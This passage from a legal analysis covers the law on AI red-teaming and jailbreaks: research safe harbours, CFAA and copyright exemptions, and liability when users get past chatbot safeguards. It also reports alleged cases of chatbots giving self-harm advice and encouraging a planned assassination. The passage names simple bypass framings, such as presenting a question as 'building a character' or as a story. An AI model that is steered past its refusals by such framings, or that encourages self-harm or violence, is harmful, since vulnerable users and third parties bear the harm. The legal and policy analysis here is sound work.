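| Risk | Main protection | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the account | A company's promise not to penalize research accounts | Applies only at companies that have made the promise |
| Contract claim | A company's promise to waive its terms for research | Covers only the kinds of test the company accepts |
| Federal prosecution under the CFAA | A 2022 Justice Department policy, and rulings that narrow the offence | The department can change its policy, which doesn't bind state prosecutors |
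| Civil suit under the CFAA | The same rulings, or the company's own permission | The 2022 policy doesn't apply |
| Claim under Section 1201 | An exemption for security research, and the Copyright Office's view of prompts | No exemption for tests of bias or harmful output |

Losing the account is the most likely of these risks. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. An artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem repeatedly lost access without warning or explanation. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and Midjourney's bans on payment cards and email addresses made it hard to start again. By contrast, as of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had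 sued anyone over its use restrictions.

Longpre et al. drew on their own experience and informal talks with colleagues, and withheld most details to protect anonymity. This evidence shows that suspensions happen, but not how often. They also acknowledge that their sample leaves out anyone who was too worried to start the research, the group it would be most important to count.

### The Justice Department's policy

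In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. To qualify, a person must access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, must try to avoid harming anyone, and must use the findings mainly to promote security or safety. Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner doesn't qualify, according to the National Law Review. Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) adds that the department will also decline to prosecute most cases based only on a breach of contract terms.

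The policy is guidance to prosecutors, so the Justice Department can withdraw it without asking Congress. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* warns that it doesn't affect civil claims, so an AI company could still sue. The department's announcement, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, is now in its web archive under a notice that it may be outdated. Archiving the announcement doesn't repeal the policy, and in 2026 CyberScoop still described newer protections as building on it. But a researcher relying on the policy should check the department's current manual for prosecutors.

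### Sandvig v. Barr

Court rulings are harder to withdraw. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to create fake profiles on job websites to test whether the sites discriminated by race or gender. The sites' terms banned false information, so the academics sued the Attorney General, arguing that the threat of prosecution under the CFAA violated their right to free speech. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., concluded that breaking a consumer website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA. Since the research would not be a crime, the court dismissed the case as moot without deciding the free speech question.

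That reasoning fits the scientist's invented pupils almost exactly, but it fits the jailbreak test less well because a prosecutor could argue that a filter is a technical barrier, not just a contract term. The department stressed technical barriers in its comments on its 2022 policy, according to Mondaq. Other courts don't have to follow Bates, and *Van Buren* left open whether a contract alone can make access unauthorized.

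### Is bias a security flaw?

If the tutor can be tricked into showing one pupil another pupil's essay, it clearly has a security flaw. Giving weaker hints to pupils with certain names is unfair, but it doesn't put anyone's data or computer at risk. A jailbreak falls somewhere between these cases because it defeats a safeguard, as an ordinary exploit does, but may produce only a homework answer.

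Longpre and colleagues propose extending the department's definition of good-faith research to cover research on any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids, which they call "safety research". The department's 2022 policy does not include this extension. The omission may make little difference to prosecution, because a bias test that only breaks a company's terms benefits from the other half of the policy and from *Sandvig*. It matters more under Section 1201, where security research has an exemption but bias research does not.

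### Why the Copyright Office refused an AI exemption

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Register of Copyrights, can exempt certain uses from Section 1201's ban on circumvention. In the round that ended in October 2024, the Librarian rejected a proposed exemption for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including whether they produce biased or harmful output.

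Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024) explains that supporters of an exemption must show that the ban will more likely than not impede lawful uses over the next three years. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), an industry group, pointed to the many signatures on an open letter calling for protection. But HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* reports that the evidence did not convince the Copyright Office that Section 1201 was significantly deterring research. The signatures suggested that researchers were worried, though perhaps more about losing their accounts than about copyright law.

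Shira Perlmutter, then the Register, gave a similar argument as her other reason for recommending refusal. Levy's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* reports that she traced the problem to companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. OpenAI could close the scientist's account even with an exemption. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Perlmutter accepted that the trustworthiness of AI was important but thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to deal with it. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson, a Copyright Office official, as saying that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

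When the Copyright Office refused the AI exemption, it clarified that common methods of AI research do not by themselves violate Section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomes this clarification, which Pathway cited against OpenEvidence. Unlike an exemption, the clarification doesn't have the force of law. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the Office must consult, had supported an AI exemption modelled on the one for security research. The case for such an exemption is a little stronger now that a court in *Reddit v. SerpApi* has accepted that a system for keeping out bots could be an access control. A researcher who sends thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot with such a system can no longer be sure that Section 1201 doesn't apply.

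The U.S. Copyright Office is already considering the next round of exemptions, which would run from October 2027 to October 2030, in its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the exemption for security research should survive. Any exemption for AI research would have to come from the ten classes of contested, new or expanded requests now open for comment. Supporters must file their first evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents theirs by 22 February 2027.

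### What companies promise

The company being tested can remove more of the legal risk than any of these authorities can. It can offer a safe harbour, which is a statement that it authorizes research done under its rules and will not take legal action over it. That can defeat a CFAA claim, because such a claim depends on a lack of authorization. The company can also waive its terms of service.

A company can't waive anyone else's rights. If the homework tutor runs on another developer's model, the tutor's operator cannot promise that the developer won't object. A company also cannot promise that nobody will prosecute. Longpre and colleagues note that generating certain images can be a crime even when done to test a model, and recommend that governments provide guidance and, where appropriate, safe harbours for such tests.

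A March 2024 survey of seven companies found that their safe harbours mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorized access to accounts, and generally did not cover jailbreaks or harmful output. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which makes the protection much less useful to someone whose findings embarrass the company. OpenAI responded to a draft of the survey paper by extending its safe harbour to "academic model safety research". But its current usage policy forbids "unsolicited safety testing", so an academic would be wise to get written confirmation before relying on the 2024 wording.

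Many promises still cover only security. IBM (2025) protects good-faith investigation of "a security flaw or vulnerability", wording taken largely from the Justice Department's definition. OpenAI invites hackers to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws" through its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for what they find. The scientist's test for weaker hints would be hard to fit into either description.

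Some bounties pay for jailbreaks, as Anthropic's did when it tested its classifiers. Participants must accept the company's choice of questions and often its rules on secrecy. For example, OpenAI's 2025 bounty for jailbreaks on biological questions required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. Secrecy is easy to justify when the answers might help someone make a weapon. It would be a poor condition for research on bias, because the people a biased model harms have an interest in the results, and publishing them gives attackers nothing to use.

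In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. CyberScoop reports that it extends to AI safety and to unintended behaviour and outputs, so it covers much of what the older definitions leave out. HackerOne has a commercial interest in companies adopting it, but researchers would also benefit because they wouldn't have to work out the limits of a different promise for every product they test. It protects them only if the company whose product they are testing has adopted it.

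### A shield for people who publish attacks?

Longpre and colleagues want AI companies to make two commitments, one legal and one technical. Under the legal commitment, a company would not sue researchers who follow a published disclosure policy, and someone outside the company would make the final decision on whether they acted in good faith. Under the technical commitment, the company would not suspend these researchers' accounts, or would at least restore them after a fair appeal. To decide who qualifies, a company could let universities or non-profit organizations vouch for researchers in advance. Each organization would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse traced to those keys. Meta already used the University of Michigan as this kind of intermediary for research on its social media data.

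In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found no sign of an appeals process at Anthropic, which now has one. But the company still decides the appeal, and the researcher may lose weeks of work while waiting.

One objection to protecting researchers is that anyone can call themselves one. Someone who posts a working jailbreak for a model that can give information about explosives might claim the same protection as a university team, while strangers copy the prompt. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour should depend on what people do, judged afterwards. A researcher would have to obey the law, avoid harming users, report the weakness promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who posted the prompt on the first day would lose the protection. They also argue that the present rules deter honest researchers rather than criminals, who ignore the terms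 of service.

This answers most of the objection but not the part about timing. The 90-day convention comes from ordinary software, where the company can usually fix the flaw before the details are published. A jailbreak may still work after 90 days, perhaps on several companies' models. For the most dangerous subjects, a better condition would require researchers to publish how often an attack succeeds and why, but to give the working text only to the developers who need it. Many researchers already hold back voluntarily, but Longpre and colleagues found that without agreed norms some share their results only with close contacts, so other researchers cannot check them.

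### Britain's planned defence

The Computer Misuse Act has no specific defence for good-faith research. Supporters of one have proposed amendments to several bills, but these were withdrawn one after another between January 2025 and February 2026, according to the CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for the change. The House of Lords considered the idea again in March 2026, and Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records a warning against a "perverse incentive" that would let people with malevolent intent escape punishment.

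The campaign proposes a legal defence, described in Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026). Defendants would have to show in court, among other things, that the benefits of their work outweighed the harm and that they took all reasonable steps to limit the risk. Portugal adopted firmer rules in 2025, which protect researchers who act only to find vulnerabilities, report them immediately, do no damage and delete any data within ten days of the repair.

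The British government has committed to some kind of defence. Security minister Dan Jarvis announced in December 2025 that it was considering one, and Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reported in May 2026 that the King's Speech had included reform of the Act in a planned National Security Bill. Soon afterwards, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* described the plans, citing people briefed on them. The defence would cover only the scanning of internet-connected systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability. They would also have to be British nationals with a particular accreditation, which about 300 people hold in a profession of nearly 70,000.

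If those details are right, the defence would not protect someone testing a chatbot. Scanning means checking from outside which systems are exposed, whereas a jailbreak test requires a conversation with the model. The rule about stopping would be just as much of a problem, because a tester discovers a jailbreak by seeing it work, and then has to repeat it many times to learn whether it works one time in two or one time in 1,000.

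The plans may change before they become law. The Home Office said it was still refining them, and the Cabinet Office announcement *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, published after the King's Speech, refers to the bill as a future measure. Meanwhile, British researchers depend on permission from the companies they test and on prosecutors choosing not to charge them. One researcher told The Record about admitting to a senior police officer that they had accessed a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer told them not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest, but an informal assurance is little use to a company trying to insure its staff.

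## Who is responsible for harm after a user bypasses the safeguards?

An AI company can enforce its ban on bypassing safeguards and can also use the ban as a defence. If someone sues over what its model wrote, the company can argue that the user broke the terms to get that answer. OpenAI has made this argument in a case about a teenager's death and in another about copyright. Neither court appears to have ruled on it.

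### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking help, gave him advice about ending his life and offered to help write a note.

OpenAI filed its answer in San Francisco Superior Court on 25 November 2025, denying that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that OpenAI said Raine had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis services or people he trusted.

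In its answer, OpenAI also claimed that any harm came at least partly from the teenager's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. OpenAI cited its rules, which require minors to have a parent's consent and prohibit anyone from using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also cited a clause in which users accept that they use the service at their "sole risk".

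The alleged bypass took no technical skill. According to the parents, their son got past the warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as "building a character". Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting their son for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The family alleges that OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave, required GPT-4o to refuse self-harm requests but also to "assume best intentions" and not ask users for clarification. If they can prove this, the misuse defence looks weak, because a user hardly bypasses a safeguard by offering an innocent explanation that OpenAI told the model to accept.

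The 100 referrals could help either side. They are evidence that a safeguard was working, but also that the conversation continued while the system kept detecting danger. A jury would need the whole record to weigh them. OpenAI submitted the transcripts under seal. According to its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the family later chose to keep only a selected portion sealed.

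The terms may give OpenAI little protection as a contract. Raine was probably young enough to cancel them, and California's courts have long refused to let a seller use a contract to escape strict liability to an injured consumer. Under strict liability, the injured person has to prove that a defective product caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. The breach matters more as evidence that Raine used ChatGPT in a way OpenAI had tried to prevent.

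No reported ruling has tested the defence. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge joined Raine to other suits against OpenAI and put challenges to the complaints on hold (Murphy, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts twelve cases in all. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, filed more suits that it expected to be added to the group. In April 2026, a federal judge let a related suit continue over a man who killed his mother and then himself, but the dispute was over whether the suit duplicated a state case (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

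### When misuse excuses a maker

American product liability law does not always excuse a maker when a customer misuses a product. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if it was "so highly extraordinary" that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and the misuse should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. If the misuse was foreseeable, the jury can still reduce the award to reflect the user's share of the fault.

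Suppose the homework tutor's operator has trained it to refuse to describe chemistry experiments that can be done at home. A pupil gets a description anyway by asking for the experiment as a scene in a story, follows it and suffers a burn that costs $100,000. If the jury finds the tutor defective and the pupil 40 percent at fault, the operator owes $60,000. The operator owes nothing if the jury decides that no reasonable operator could have expected the story request.

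A company will find it hard to argue that it could not foresee a trick this common, and its terms of service make the argument harder. A company that forbids users to bypass safeguards has plainly foreseen that some will try. OpenAI's answer in Raine lists "unforeseeable use" alongside four other descriptions, as defendants normally do when pleading alternatives. But the rule OpenAI cites to show that the use was improper is also evidence that the use was foreseeable.

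All this assumes that a chatbot is a product. Strict product liability does not cover services, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a post from a University of Minnesota law journal, points out that courts have usually treated software as a service. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software based service" in the California cases.

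The leading ruling so far concerns Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims go ahead after her son's suicide. National Law Review takes this to mean that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, describes the question as still open. The judge treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed, and she decided only whether the suit could continue. The parties then settled.

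A plaintiff who can't use product liability can still sue for negligence. The plaintiff then has to show that the company was careless, and foreseeability matters just as much.

### A weakness that everyone knows about

Jailbreaks are highly foreseeable, since developers measure how often they succeed and publish the rates. The law on intervening acts also favours the injured person. Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a third person's act does not relieve a defendant of liability if the risk of that very act is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. In the usual example, someone who carelessly leaves a customer's door unlocked can't escape liability by blaming the burglar, because the lock was meant to keep burglars out. Similarly, developers build safeguards against dangerous requests because some users will make them.

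A weakness that nobody can remove is an awkward basis for calling a design defective. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a California jury can weigh how serious and how likely the danger was against the feasibility and cost of a safer design. If every language model can be jailbroken, a plaintiff can't cite a competitor's jailbreak-proof model as the safer design. The better argument is that the company knew refusals would sometimes fail and should have added a safeguard that doesn't depend on them, such as ending the conversation or telling a parent.

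After the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced alerts for parents whose teenager may be in distress. It also stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. These changes suggest that a safer design was feasible, but not that it would have prevented this death. Many courts keep evidence of such later changes from the jury so that companies aren't punished for making them. California's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version of this rule does not apply to strict liability.

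### A determined user

The more effort a user puts into bypassing the safeguards, the stronger the company's defense. A teenager who says a question is for a story is doing what millions of people do. But a specialist who spends 30 hours defeating a classifier has made a deliberate choice at every step, and a jury could reasonably hold that person alone responsible for the resulting harm.

New York law is more generous to companies. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker was injured through the gap. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a defective design, even if it could have foreseen that a customer would alter the gate. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the same court added that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard.

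Whether a jailbreak resembles the hole in the gate depends on how the user carries it out. A user who jailbreaks a model with a prompt has misused the model but not altered it, because the prompt leaves its weights unchanged. Downloading an open model and training its refusals away does change the weights, which is much closer to what the factory did when it cut the hole in the gate.

Families and survivors of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University are suing OpenAI in federal court in Florida over the gunman's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their complaints,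 and in November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

A jailbreak would help both sides in a case like that. It would show that the company had tried to withhold the answer, which is evidence against carelessness. But if the company had classified the answer as too dangerous to give, it would struggle to argue later that the answer was harmless. The plaintiff would also have to prove that the answer made a difference, which is difficult if a web search would have turned up the same information.

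A court may find that a chatbot encouraged a crime without considering whether its maker is liable. Krook discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II and told a companion chatbot about the plan. The chatbot replied that it was "very wise". In 2023 an English judge accepted that this encouragement was part of the reason for Chail's actions, but Chail was the only defendant, and the judge did not examine the company's liability.

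Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The same law preserves arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so these defendants can still raise a user's misuse as a defence.

The European Union's new product liability directive expressly treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Makers must allow for reasonably foreseeable use, which under the directive's recitals includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. A maker remains fully liable when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, and the recitals give the example of an attacker who exploits a security weakness. A court can reduce the award if the injured person was also at fault. Someone whose assistant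 obeyed an injection hidden in an email could therefore recover in full if the assistant was defective, while someone harmed by their own jailbreak might recover less or nothing.

### The New York Times and its prompts

In the New York Times copyright case, the user was also the party claiming harm. The newspaper had attached examples to its complaint in which ChatGPT reproduced its articles nearly word for word. OpenAI responded that the Times had "hacked" ChatGPT, telling the court that the newspaper had paid someone to produce the examples and that this had taken tens of thousands of attempts. The Times answered that it had only prompted the model with the opening words or sentences of its own articles, and called the accusation false and irrelevant.

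The accusation is largely irrelevant to the claim that OpenAI copied articles to train its models, because that copying, lawful or not, took place before anybody typed a prompt. It matters more to the claim about what the models produce, since OpenAI can argue that ordinary users don't get whole articles and that the examples therefore show a rare fault rather than a substitute for a subscription.

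In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims continue, including a claim that OpenAI contributed to infringement by its users. At that stage he had to assume that the complaint's allegations were true, so he did not decide whether the prompts were improper. The news organizations asked for a large sample of ChatGPT conversations, partly to rebut the hacking accusation. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. The sample is a much better way to settle the point than arguing about the word "hack", because it can show how often people received newspaper text without trying to.

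### Who makes the output?

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled more directly on whether the user or the operator is responsible for an output. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs when a user simply asked for them. OpenAI argued that the user was responsible, since the text appeared only in response to the user's prompt.

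The court held OpenAI responsible. It reasoned that OpenAI ran the models, had chosen the training data and was responsible for the models memorizing the lyrics, so its systems had largely determined the output. The court also found that the models themselves contained the lyrics, a separate infringement that involved no user. It rejected GEMA's further claim that attributing altered lyrics to a songwriter violated personality rights. The judgment was open to appeal when issued.

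The judges noted that the prompts were simple, which limits how far the ruling applies to jailbreaks. A user who pastes in half a song and spends hours getting the model to produce the rest contributes far more to the output, and a German court could decide that case differently. The finding that the model contains copies would still hold, because it doesn't depend on the prompt.

American companies have a related argument under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what other people write. OpenAI relies on it in Raine. The argument is weak because ChatGPT's answers are not another person's writing, unless a court accepts that the user's prompts in effect created them.

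Plaintiffs try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. This worked in June 2026, when a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* quotes the judge's finding that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on the platform". Design and content are harder to separate after a jailbreak, because the plaintiff's complaint is usually about the words the model wrote.

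### What regulators require of providers

The EU's AI Act does not make jailbreaking an offence. Its duties fall mainly on providers, the companies that develop AI systems or models and put them on the market. Organizations that use AI also have some duties, but the Act excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires | When it applies |
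|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses, including through manipulated inputs | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Adversarial testing, and steps to reduce the risks it reveals | Since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
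| China's interim measures on generative AI | Providers of services to the public in China | Action against unlawful content and against users who break the law | Since 15 August 2023 |

Article 15 was due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed it. "High-risk" refers to listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and some kinds of education. The homework tutor could count as high-risk if it assesses pupils and uses the results to steer their learning, but probably not if it only gives hints. Article 15 protects against "unauthorised third parties". That phrase clearly covers a stranger who plants an injection in a document, but it fits the pupil less well because the operator authorized the pupil to use the tutor.

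Article 9, which has the same starting dates, fills that gap by requiring providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", defined as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. A pupil trying to get the answers out of an AI tutor fits this definition almost perfectly, so the provider must plan for it even if the terms of use forbid it.

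Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models classed as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must test these models adversarially and document the tests. The Act doesn't require a model to withstand every attack, a standard no published defence has met. A provider that breaks the rules on general-purpose models can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

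The general-purpose AI code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how a provider can show that it complies. Its safety and security chapter calls for safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the duties in Article 55 by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined.

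China's measures give providers more responsibility for individual users. A provider that discovers unlawful content must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model (for instance, by further training), and report the matter. If it finds a user breaking the law through its service, it must keep records, report to the authorities, and act against the user, with steps ranging from a warning to closing the account. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decide for themselves whom to suspend. The Chinese measures also require users to obey the law but do not make getting past a refusal unlawful in itself.

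Krook would add criminal penalties for developers, with strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risk. For these offences, a prosecutor would not have to prove that the developer was at fault. The law would need to specify how much of the harm caused by a determined jailbreaker is attributed to the developer. Otherwise, a company could be guilty of a crime because a stranger bypassed its safeguards after months of trying.

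### The state lawsuits

American states have mostly relied on consumer protection law. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The complaints also allege that some of its guardrails are easy to circumvent. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) likewise contrasts how OpenAI marketed ChatGPT with how it designed it.

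This kind of claim avoids much of the misuse defence because the alleged wrong is what OpenAI told the public. If a child gets past a safeguard with a one-line excuse, the state can use that as evidence, whether or not the child broke the terms. OpenAI could answer that it never promised perfect safeguards and that it publishes tests in which they fail. A court would then have to decide what an ordinary parent understood from the marketing, since few parents read the technical report released with a new model.
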